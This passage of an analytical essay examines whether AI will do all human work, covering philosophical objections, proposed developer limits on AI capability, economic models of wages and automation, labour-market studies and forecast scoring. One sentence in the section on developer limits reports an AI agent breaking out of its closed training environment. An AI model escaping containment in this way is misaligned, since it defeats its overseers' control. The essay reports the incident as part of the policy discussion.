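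The claim that machines will do everything does not depend on who wins this dispute, because Searle assumes from the start that the answers are perfect. The Navier–Stokes proof is equally valid whether or not anything in OpenAI's computers understood it. Lack of understanding would limit what machines can do only if it made them fail at some task, which is a separate, testable prediction. Searle's argument does apply if understanding itself counts as something people do, but then the claim is no longer about work.

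### Finding the means

The premise that people will find out how to build such a machine faces more serious objections. Landgrebe and Smith accept that a computer could run an accurate model of a brain, but they deny that anyone can obtain such a model. A full physical simulation would require knowing the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

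They also argue that a machine cannot learn the model from data, because human behaviour is "non-ergodic", meaning that an average over many cases can be a bad guide to what happens in any one of them over time. They illustrate the term with a gamble borrowed from Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average over all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, but a few enormous winners account for that growth. Almost everyone who keeps playing loses about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95.

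Machine learning works by reducing the average error on past examples. This guarantees a low error on future cases only if they come from the same distribution as the past ones, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that in human affairs they never do.

Rapaport pointed out that the book version of this argument rules out only the kinds of mathematical model now known. He also asked why the model has to be perfect. People drive imperfectly, and a self-driving car would be an improvement if it had fewer serious accidents than they do. Landgrebe and Smith weaken their own argument when they concede that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic events "without any preparation". The brain does this without a complete model of the world, so a machine should not need one either.

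They also predict that machines "will not be able to cope" with sequences of text that are absent from their training material. They wrote this in October 2026, a month after OpenAI published a proof that nobody had written before. They could reply that mathematics has strict rules, and that their argument concerns open-ended situations such as conversation. That would save the thesis, but it would no longer apply to a large part of mental work.

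van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, went further and offered a mathematical proof. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and argue that learning to reproduce it from data is intractable, meaning that the time and data required grow so fast with the complexity of the situations that no realistic amount would be enough.

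They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She must find a program A, within a fixed size limit, that does slightly better than chance at behaving as a person might:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. If 5 behaviours out of 100 would pass as human, picking at random succeeds 5% of the time. Dr. Ingenia has to beat that by ε(n), a margin that may shrink, but not too quickly, as the situations become more complex (n measures their size). She doesn't have to succeed every time she tries.

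The proof works by contradiction. It uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which computer scientists already knew to be intractable. The solver receives examples from an unknown source and must determine whether a short, efficient program predicts them perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. A program that clearly beat chance would show that the perfect predictor exists, and repeated failure would show that it does not. She would then have solved an intractable problem efficiently, so her method cannot exist.

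Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. It starts with examples of human behaviour, but its proof allows examples from almost any source, including ones people would never encounter, such as the output of a cryptographic function designed to be unpredictable. Human behaviour is highly structured (a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for instance), so a method could learn it well while failing to predict the cryptographic function's output.

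Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would imply that learning to tell dark images from bright ones is intractable, when in fact it is easy. The theorem therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists had long known. It does not settle whether such a method can learn human behaviour, and Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that one can.

Guerzhoy doubts one possible repair to the proof, the claim that people can carry out any algorithm, however unpredictable its results, because human working memory is small. People can do more with pen and paper, but the written steps could then go into the training data and make the learning easier.

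*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) also argues against the view that no physical process could feasibly produce human-level language. Creatures that talk have already evolved on Earth, so either the problem is easier than it looks or something extremely unlikely happened here. This is a good reason to think the task is possible, but it doesn't show how long engineers will need, because evolution took billions of years and did not learn from records of human behaviour.

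Even if the theorem were repaired, it would be about imitating humans. Machines might still do every kind of work in ways that no person would. For example, a proof that no mathematician had been able to find could be correct without looking like a human's work.

### From "possible in principle" to "will be built"

The surviving part of van Rooij and colleagues' case concerns the word "inevitable". They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed must show that a workable way of searching exists, and they quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread". None of the objections so far proves that machines must fall short of people, but refuting them all would show only that success is possible.

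The sun shows that nuclear fusion works, just as the brain shows that intelligence works. Physicists have been trying to build fusion power stations since the 1950s, but despite sound physics and government funding, decades of effort have not produced a commercial plant. Similarly, when OpenAI or Mechanize announces that it intends to automate most or all work, this is evidence that capable people are trying. That makes success more likely than if nobody were trying, but how likely it is depends on what their systems can do.

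AI's record on this is much better than sceptics expected. *Russell's Teapot*, an article the Institute for New Economic Thinking published in spring 2026, said the industry's approach had "reached a dead end". The proofs that followed within months make that verdict look badly wrong, but they are mainly evidence about work in which a computer can check the answer, which is not the case in most jobs.

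Success also requires money and permission. Engineers know how to build supersonic airliners, but airlines have flown none since Concorde retired in 2003, because too few passengers would pay enough. Biologists have been able to clone sheep since 1996, but many countries ban cloning people.

AI developers themselves now say society might want to hold AI back. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), by Altman and company president Greg Brockman, proposes that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes them as saying they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

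They argue that the limits should be "evolving", so they can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

They suggest perplexity as a yardstick, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A perplexity of 8 means the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among eight equally likely words, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ", though it would not directly measure how well a robot uses its hands.

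Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, called the principles a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, because the principles would require a developer that could never demonstrate the safeguards to stop. There are also signs that developers will accept some delay. OpenAI says it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models after an AI agent broke out of its closed training environment in September. On the day of OpenAI's proposal, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development and, as Landymore reported, said that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

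The proposal concerns how far AI may *exceed* people, so a limit set above the human level would still allow machines to do everything people can do. But it undermines the idea that this outcome is inevitable, because Altman and Brockman describe a future in which people could decide against going further. Sutskever took a similar view in a post he wrote with them before he left OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence* reported their view that the public should set the limits on such systems democratically.

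Doubts about the separate premises also add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is 99% sure that people are wholly physical, 95% sure that a computer could then match them, 80% sure that engineers would then find the means, and 70% sure that money and permission would follow. The chance that all four hold is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 53%. Most of the doubt comes from the last two premises, which are missing from Sutskever's sentence.

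### Claims without a date

The word "eventually" makes the argument look stronger than this, because it allows unlimited time. If engineers had only a 1% chance of succeeding each year, they would have a 63% chance of succeeding within a century and 99% within 500 years. These figures hold only if they never stop trying. If each year also brought a 0.5% chance of a permanent ban or a collapse of civilisation, their chance of ever succeeding would be only about two in three.

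Allowing unlimited time also makes the claim impossible to refute with evidence. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said that machines could already think, learn and create. He added, in a passage that van Rooij and colleagues quote, that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Sixty-nine years later one can call Simon overconfident, but nobody can show that his prediction was wrong, because he never said when the visible future would end. Conversely, a single success would refute Landgrebe and Smith's claim that no machine will *ever* achieve AGI, but no number of failures could prove it.

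INET compares such predictions to Bertrand Russell's teapot, an imaginary china pot orbiting the sun, too small for any telescope to find. Russell argued that anyone who asserts such a thing must supply evidence, and can't demand belief merely because nobody can disprove it. The comparison is fair to executives who offer only confidence, but unfair to the argument from physics. Astronomers can't name the year the sun will burn out, but people accept their prediction because a well-tested theory supports it. A claim that no observation could refute may still be coherent, well supported and true.

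This argument is useless for planning, however. The brain was just as much a biological computer in 1957 as it is now, so that fact cannot explain why AI should match it in ten years rather than two hundred. Sutskever's estimate of three, five or maybe ten years therefore needed separate evidence about the pace of progress.

Investors need a date even more than planners do, because money that arrives later is worth less today. For an investor who wants a return of 10% a year, $1,000 of profit T years from now is worth 1,000/1.1^T dollars today. The 2023 survey's two headline dates are 2047 and 2116. That profit is worth about $135 if it arrives in 2047, but only 19 cents if it arrives in 2116.

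## Whether AI that can do every task would do all the work

The two strongest readings of "everything humans can do" are that AI will do all the work and that paid work will end. Neither would follow even if AI could do every task better than any person. Employers care what a worker costs as well as how good the worker is, and there may not be enough machines to do all the work.

### Why the better worker does not always get the job

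Economists usually make this point with comparative advantage, which David Ricardo developed two centuries ago to explain trade between countries. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less other output to do it than its rivals would. Even someone who is worse than everyone else at every job can have a comparative advantage in one.

Suppose an economy produces only circuit designs and medical consultations, and has 100 hours of AI time and 100 hours of human time to divide between them.

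| One hour of | Produces this many designs | Or this many consultations |
|---|---|---|
| AI time | 20 | 10 |
| Human time | 1 | 2 |

Suppose AI is twenty times as productive as a person at designing circuits and five times as productive at seeing patients. AI and people each have 100 hours to work, and patients need 200 consultations. If AI provides the consultations, they take 20 hours, and it makes 1,600 designs in the remaining 80. People make another 100, for a total of 1,700. If people see the patients instead, that takes all their time, but AI can spend its full 100 hours on designs and make 2,000. The patients get the same care and the economy gains 300 designs, so the AI's owner does better by paying people to see patients.

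The example also shows how much the AI's owner would pay for human work. In an hour, a person sees two patients, which saves the AI 12 minutes, enough time to make four designs. The owner would therefore pay at most four designs for that hour. The person would refuse less than one design, because they could make one alone in the same time. The bargain depends on AI time being scarce, because saving 12 minutes would be worth nothing to an owner with unlimited AI time.

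The economics writer Noah Smith applies this reasoning to AI in his Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, a given amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The human should see the patient, even though the AI is five times better at it, because the computing power produces more value in electrical engineering.

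Smith says only that plentiful, well-paid work is possible, and only if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people in the same way. That limit could be a shortage of computing power, which human brains do not need, or a legal restriction on the land and energy that data centres may use.

Technologists often reply that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's most valuable uses, so AI always has something more valuable to do than the work people do. He adds that if income per person reached $10 million a year, rich people would willingly pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. But a rich patient has no reason to pay a human doctor $2,000 if an AI consultation of the same quality costs $5. The doctor's pay depends on what the AI's time is worth in other uses, and patients' wealth raises that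 pay only if it also raises the value of the AI's time elsewhere.

Smith himself raises the most serious objection. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers collapsed after motor vehicles arrived, because city land and the human time spent looking after them had more profitable uses. People and AI compete for energy in a similar way. In the example above, suppose that growing one person's food for a day takes land on which a data centre could produce 50 designs. Someone who works eight hours earns the value of at most 32 designs, so they cannot afford a day's food even though they have a job.

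He thinks this outcome is unlikely. The cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of computing. He also expects governments to step in before people starve. Both expectations are reasonable, but neither follows from comparative advantage. That principle ensures that a person has something useful to do, but not that the pay covers the cost of living.

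### Restrepo's model: the machine sets the wage

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, worked out where wages would settle. Pascual Restrepo is an economist at Yale who discloses that he has advised Anthropic, as a member of its Economic Advisory Council, since May 2025. He makes two assumptions: for every kind of work, some finite amount of computing can reproduce what a person does, and the total supply of computing grows without limit. For each kind of work, he writes

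X = L + Q/α

where X is the amount of work done, L is human labour, Q is the computing power used, and α is the computing power needed to replace one unit of human labour. Physical work fits into the same equation, because he lets Q include the energy that machines use.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. If the amount of it stayed fixed while output kept growing, its price would rise without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, logistics, science and national security. The economy can keep growing without more supplementary work, and the price of that work stays within limits. He suggests the arts, hospitality, customer support, judicial work and perhaps academic economics as examples.

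He concludes that AI will eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, rather than specialising in some kinds and leaving the rest to people, as Ricardo's principle might seem to suggest. Suppose that people did all the farming and AI did everything else. Each time computing power doubled, the output of everything except food would double too. Food would become so valuable that it would be worth using some of the computing power for farming. The same would happen with any bottleneck work that only people did, though they could keep doing it alongside AI.

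Once AI can do a job, the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker caps the wage. If one unit of computing adds A to the economy's output, a worker whom α units can replace will earn at most A × α, because an employer asked for more would use the computing instead. In the earlier example, 12 minutes of AI time, worth four designs, replaces an hour of human work, so the cap is four designs an hour. People in supplementary work that AI has not taken over earn even less than their cap, which is why employers leave that work to them.

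Labour's share of income shrinks because the supply of computing grows and the supply of people, in the model, does not. Let H be the computing power needed to replace everybody's work. Labour's share can then be no larger than

H/(Q + H)

where Q is now all the computing power in the economy. When Q equals H, the limit is one half. When Q is 99 times H, it is 1%, and it tends to zero as Q grows.

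That is a long way off on Restrepo's own figures. Citing a 2023 estimate, he puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second. He puts a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. At the lower figure, eight billion brains come to 8 × 10²⁴, or 8,000 times the computers' capacity. Computing capacity would then have to double about 20 times before the limit on labour's share fell to 1%, or about 30 times if the higher figure for the brain is right.

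Wages need not fall to near zero even if labor's share of income does. Restrepo proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, since workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The proof covers workers as a group, so some could still lose. It also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources, but a zone without AI would still need land and energy, the same problem horses had. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of both, and that even if it did not, the sum of wages and returns to land would rise, though workers who own no land could still lose.

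In an extension of the model, AI also does scientific research, so each unit of computing produces more as technology improves. Restrepo's equation for output then implies that wages rise with technology, but more slowly than output. The same economy could therefore have both Smith's well-paid workers and Restrepo's vanishing labour share. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026), in *Discussion*, commend Restrepo's paper and call the future it describes possible and radical. The paper's title refers to the idea that the economy would collapse today if half of all workers stopped working, but they "would not be missed" in the world he models.

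### What the cap comes to in dollars

Restrepo doesn't put a dollar figure on the cap, but we can estimate one from the price of computing and the brain's processing rate. Suppose a chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for $3 an hour, a round figure close to what Nvidia's H100 cost to rent in 2025. The results scale in proportion to this price. Suppose also that replacing a worker takes as much computing as the worker's brain does.

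| Brain's rate (operations a second) | Chips needed | Cap on hourly wage | Cap for a 2,000-hour year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $3 | $6,000 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 | $30 | $60,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | $300 | $600,000 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | $3,000 | $6 million |

At the bottom of the range, the cap is below the American federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and at the top it would limit the pay of only a few chief executives and film stars. Restrepo starts the range at 10¹⁶ on one page and at 10¹⁵ on another, a tenfold difference that is enough to turn an ordinary salary into one that nobody in a rich country could live on. But if the price of computing halved every two years, even the $3,000 cap would fall to about $3 in twenty years. So if computing keeps getting cheaper, uncertainty about the brain affects when the cap becomes low more than whether it does.

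The brain's rate of computation is also a poor guide to how much computing a job needs, because machines can work differently from brains. A machine can do sums with a tiny fraction of the computing an accountant's brain does, but it might need far more than a brain does to fold laundry.

Today's chip rent is a poor guide too, because it reflects what today's AI can earn. If software that could do an engineer's job while running on one chip appeared tomorrow, employers would compete for chips, and the rent would rise towards an engineer's pay until manufacturers made enough chips to meet demand. Smith's argument about scarcity is strongest during that shortage.

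### Customers, courts and slow employers

The cap applies only if a machine can replace the worker at some price, and customers may not accept a machine. Restrepo expects that most of them would, given enough computing power. He imagines an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly and is available at any hour, and asks who would still insist on a human. Many people might agree with him about therapy, but concert audiences pay partly to see a human perform, which no amount of computing power can provide.

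For work that only a human can do, α is infinite and the cap disappears. Whether this keeps labour's share of income above zero depends on how people spend their money as they grow richer. If they always spent a tenth of their income on services that only a human could provide, labour's share could never fall much below a tenth, but if they bought the same few concert tickets however rich they became, the share would still tend to zero. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer matters more to the long-run result than any estimate of the brain.

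The law can also require a person to do part of the work. Court reporters are among the workers whose tasks AI is best able to do, but in most American jurisdictions a human must certify the transcript. Richmond (2026) gives this example in *The AI jobs transition framework*, an OpenAI report published in April. Richmond also notes that a legal requirement protects the role but not the number of people in it, because fewer lawyers may be enough if AI lets each one handle far more cases.

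Richmond's framework covers 921 American occupations with about 148 million jobs (the report elsewhere gives 153.7 million). It sorts them by how much of the work AI could do, whether a person remains necessary, and whether demand would grow if the service became cheaper. A person can be necessary for legal accountability, a relationship such as teaching, or physical work.

| Category | Share of jobs | What puts a job there | Examples | Rise in unemployment rate, early 2024 to early 2026 |
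|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | AI can do much of it, no strong need for a person, too little extra demand | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers | 0.3 points |
| Will reorganise | 24% | AI can do much of it, a person is necessary, too little extra demand | Lawyers, accountants | 0.3 points |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | AI can do much of it, and lower prices bring in many more customers | Tutors, financial advisers | 0.3 points |
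| Less immediate change | 46% | No clear near-term outcome, often because the work is physical | Electricians, roofers | 0.6 points |

The examples come from OpenAI's short summary *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which stresses that the categories do not predict how many jobs will disappear. Unemployment has risen most in the category that Richmond expects AI to affect least.

If AI makes a service cheaper, demand may rise enough to increase employment, as in the Jevons paradox. Suppose AI reduces the labour needed for each unit of a service by 10%, and the price also falls by 10%. Employment then grows only if sales rise by more than about 11%, since 0.9 × 1.11 ≈ 1. Richmond estimates that a 10% fall in price would raise demand for home health aides by 8%, which would leave about 3% fewer jobs. If sales of a service rose by 15%, it would have 3.5% more jobs.

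These demand estimates are the weakest part of the framework. OpenAI's own model, GPT-5.4, produced them from descriptions of each occupation, and Richmond calls them rough. The estimate for teachers is between 3% and 4.5%, while a study of Wisconsin teachers that the report cites as broadly consistent implies about 7%.

The framework looks only two or three years ahead, and much of it would no longer apply if AI could do every task. It places 46% of jobs in the category of less immediate change, largely because today's AI cannot wire a house or repair a roof. If robots could do such physical work, only the law, personal relationships and extra demand would keep people employed. Richmond accepts that automation could eventually cut costs so far that even strong demand would not save the jobs.

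### Narayanan's case for slow change

Narayanan argued in a July 2026 keynote, which he published in AI as Normal Technology, that employers may take decades to use what AI can already do, partly because they cannot leave unreliable AI unsupervised. His team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years. The models' accuracy rose dramatically, but their reliability, which includes giving consistent results and recognising their own mistakes, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

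He also argues that AI speeds up only part of most jobs. Software engineers decide what to build, write the code, and then test, maintain and answer for it. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work, and he thinks it is the only part that AI is speeding up. He compares the engineer of the future to a crane operator, who directs a machine that does the heavy lifting. In an interview quoted in *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026), he says AI will do "any task in the economy that you can specify precisely enough". People will keep the work that nobody can specify in advance, including deciding what to do next.

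This account is persuasive for AI that is good at well-defined tasks and unreliable at the rest, but less so for AI that can do everything people do, because that includes deciding what to build. Narayanan's answer is partly political. He says that an economy in which AI owned and ran companies would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, however well the AI behaved, and that people should use laws and politics to prevent it, though he accepts that this will be hard. His prediction that people will stay in charge therefore depends on their choosing to, and on companies that keep humans in control surviving competition from those that don't.

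New kinds of work may also replace the old. OpenAI (2025) cites a study finding that most Americans work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. Narayanan gives the example of cash machines, which made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and hired more tellers. American teller numbers have since fallen, as customers moved to banking by phone. The historical record is good evidence that people will keep inventing work. But it is weak evidence about who will do that work, because cash machines could not do the rest of a teller's job, and no earlier technology could do every new task that people thought of. If AI can, new occupations will go to whoever does them more cheaply, just like old ones.

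### What employment data show so far

The largest recent study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American employees a month at its client firms, up to June 2026. It found no widespread job losses from AI. Total employment at these firms had grown by about 6% since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

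Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. It arose mainly because firms hired fewer young people, not because of dismissals, and it was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

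Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all this. The gap shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and it is larger in their data than in national surveys. Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT, as *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) argues. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and neither interest rates nor remote work readily explains why it is concentrated among young workers in jobs that AI automates. AI is probably part of the cause, but how large a part is unknown.

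Household survey data do not show the same damage. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the American government's monthly survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026. Their unemployment rate did not jump from earlier summers, or rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. The two studies can both be right, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop is missing from the payroll figures for exposed occupations but is not unemployed.

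Other researchers compare employers or workers that use AI with those that do not. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which found that AI adoption was not the main driver of the fall in early-career employment in Denmark. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022, but total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. Comparing users with non-users tests AI's role more directly, but firms that adopt AI differ from other firms in many ways, and a firm may stop hiring because it expects to use AI later.

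Studies also disagree about pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a study by the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations by how much people use Anthropic's Claude for their tasks. They report a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023 and no detectable effect on employment. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment came through jobs, not base pay. At most one of these can be the general pattern, and the payroll study has much more detailed data.

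According to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had gained a promotion or other advancement related to it. But laid-off workers may not know the real reason they lost their jobs, and the job-loss figure leaves out people who were never hired, the group that the payroll data suggest is worst affected.

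These studies count against the claim that AI has already caused mass unemployment, and they make the fastest predicted timelines for automating office work look less likely. They are much less informative about a future in which AI can do everything, because they all describe an economy in which it cannot. While AI does only some of a worker's tasks, it can make the remaining ones more valuable. In one version of Restrepo's model, where software improves suddenly and computing is plentiful, pay can rise while AI takes over most of a worker's tasks, then drop when AI can do the last one too. Healthy employment and rising pay today would therefore be consistent with both that outcome and a future in which people always have work. Falling employment among 23-year-old programmers would not settle the question either, since the decline might not spread to other workers.

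Occupations in which AI already does nearly all the tasks are a better guide. Narayanan's most striking example is translation. He says that AI came close to human quality nearly a decade ago and that the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research finding that demand for freelancers with easily replaced skills, including translation, fell sharply after ChatGPT's release. Translators may therefore have lost a good deal of work even if their number has stayed stable.

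## What makes a statement a testable forecast

Suppose someone predicted ten years ago that AI would replace translators. With the number of translators stable but freelance work down, both the speaker and the critics could now claim to have been right. Employment figures can't settle the argument because the speaker never said what "replace" meant.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed a similar problem in the 1980s. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts that Tetlock was struck by how fundamentally highly respected experts on the cold war disagreed about how the war was going. Tetlock then asked experts for the probabilities of specific events and later compared their answers with what happened.

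To be a testable forecast, a statement needs to describe an event and give a date, a probability and a resolution rule, which is the agreed way of deciding on that date whether the event happened. Some possible result must also count against the speaker.

AI leaders often supply only some of these. At Davos in January 2025, Amodei said that by 2026 or 2027 there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things", as Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported. The deadline is clear enough, but he did not say who would judge or how. At the end of 2027, a supporter could cite AI's mathematical proofs while a critic objected that it still couldn't wash the dishes, and they would have no agreed way to settle the disagreement.

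A sceptic must be able to accept the resolution rule before the result is known. The judge should not be the speaker or anyone who profits from the answer, and the test should be described in enough detail for a stranger to run it. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a majority vote of its panel to decide whether AGI exists. A vote can deal with cases nobody foresaw, but it means the panellists are partly forecasting one another's opinions.

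Even if the event is clear and the judge is fair, a speaker may run no risk of being proved wrong. For example, "AI will change how some people work by 2030" is certain to come true.

### The Brier score

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a way of scoring weather forecasts that researchers now use for forecasts of all kinds. For a single yes-or-no event, the Brier score is

(p − o)²

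where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 90% to an event that fails to happen scores 0.9² = 0.81, but would have scored only 0.01 if it had happened. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts.

The squaring rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p. The score they should expect is

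q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who believes an event has probability q but announces p should expect to score (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Announcing a different probability can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when p equals q. A chief executive who privately believes 60% but announces 90% to impress investors should therefore expect to score 0.33 instead of 0.24.

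One forecast is not enough to judge a forecaster, because even a good forecaster's 90% predictions should fail one time in ten. Forecasters also have to be compared on the same questions, because anyone can get an excellent score on easy ones, for example by forecasting a 1% chance of rain in the Sahara every day.

A person who never gives a probability can't be scored. Amodei warned in 2025 that AI "could" wipe out half of entry-level office jobs. If the jobs survive, his Brier score (lower is better) would be 0.04 if he meant a 20% chance and 0.49 if he meant 70%.

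In March 2025, Anthropic told the American government that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Some of the company's wording suggested a probability above 50%, and some suggested much less. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published in late 2025, Redwood Research assumed 50% for Anthropic and gave its own estimate of about 6%. If powerful AI does not arrive in time, Anthropic would score 0.25 and Redwood 0.004, where lower is better. If it does, Anthropic would still score 0.25 and Redwood would score 0.88.

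Gizmodo reports Musk as saying that AI will "100%" exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. A forecast of 100% gets either the best or the worst possible score, but this one can't be scored unless someone works out how to measure the combined intelligence of humanity.

Counting hits and misses is simpler than scoring probabilities, but less informative. The annual State of AI Report publicly grades its own predictions, and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025. Without probabilities, readers can't know whether a hit rate of 48% reflects poor judgement or bold predictions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) is easier to judge because it states probabilities. In each of five categories, including video games and mathematics, it gives AI about an 80% chance of managing one named task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing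 a harder one. If those probabilities are well calibrated, AI should manage about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones.

### Rewriting two broad claims

Sutskever's claim that AI will do all the things people can do could become a forecast like this:

> By 31 December 2030, an AI system on general sale will complete at least 90% of 500 paid remote jobs, drawn at random from those posted that year on three named freelance sites. It will get no human help after the brief and will cost no more than half what the client paid a freelancer. The probability that all of this happens is 60%.

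The resolution rule might count a job as completed if independent reviewers, who don't know which version came from the AI, judge the AI's version at least as good as the freelancer's. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark built from real freelance projects, already uses a similar method. Drawing the jobs in the final year stops developers from training their systems on them. If the AI completes 70% of the jobs, the forecast has failed, even if the system is impressive in other ways.

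But this forecast narrows "everything" to work that a client can describe in a brief, receive over the internet and judge when it arrives. It excludes nursing, plumbing, and running a team for five years and answering for its mistakes. The remaining work is close to what Narayanan already expects AI to do, which is tasks that somebody can specify precisely enough. If the forecast came true, it would therefore support much less than Sutskever claimed. It could also fail because of the price limit, which he would consider irrelevant, for example if an AI did every job perfectly but cost 60% of the freelancer's fee.

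Musk's prediction of optional work within ten to twenty years needs a different kind of test:

> There is a 50% chance that in 2045 fewer than 20% of Americans aged 25 to 54 will have a paid job, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the median household's income will buy at least as much as it did in 2025.

About 80% of that age group have a job now. The condition about income is necessary because a depression would also reduce employment, and Musk was predicting abundance. The forecast could still fail in the world he described if people who no longer needed to work kept their jobs for companionship or status. Surveying people about whether they would be comfortable without a job would be closer to measuring what "optional" means, but their answers would be less reliable than a count of who has one.

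Redwood Research also narrowed Anthropic's prediction when rewriting it. Amodei's description of powerful AI includes the ability to write "extremely good novels", but judges could disagree about which novels qualify. Redwood kept three abilities that are easier to check: automating AI research, automating the scientific research and development that people can do remotely at most companies, and automating the vast majority of remote office jobs. It would count the prediction as clearly false if AI systems obviously had none of these abilities by the start of July 2027. Outsiders might still have to wait for an answer if developers kept their strongest systems private.

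### Testing a distant claim through nearer ones

Nobody can check a prediction about 2045 today, but people who disagree about 2045 often disagree about next year too. Suppose an optimist gives some milestone an 80% chance of happening by next December and a sceptic gives it 20%. If it happens, an observer should multiply the odds that the optimist is right by four (0.8/0.2), and if it doesn't, divide them by four. Three such successes would multiply the odds by 64 if each added new information, but successes on three similar mathematics tests would count for much less.

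Redwood Research worked backwards in this way from the arrival of powerful AI in March 2027. If progress were reasonably smooth, AI would have to make research engineers at AI companies 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times as fast by June and around five times as fast by September. By December it would have to automate all or nearly all of their work. Redwood thought this unlikely and expected AI to make them only about twice as fast by early 2027.

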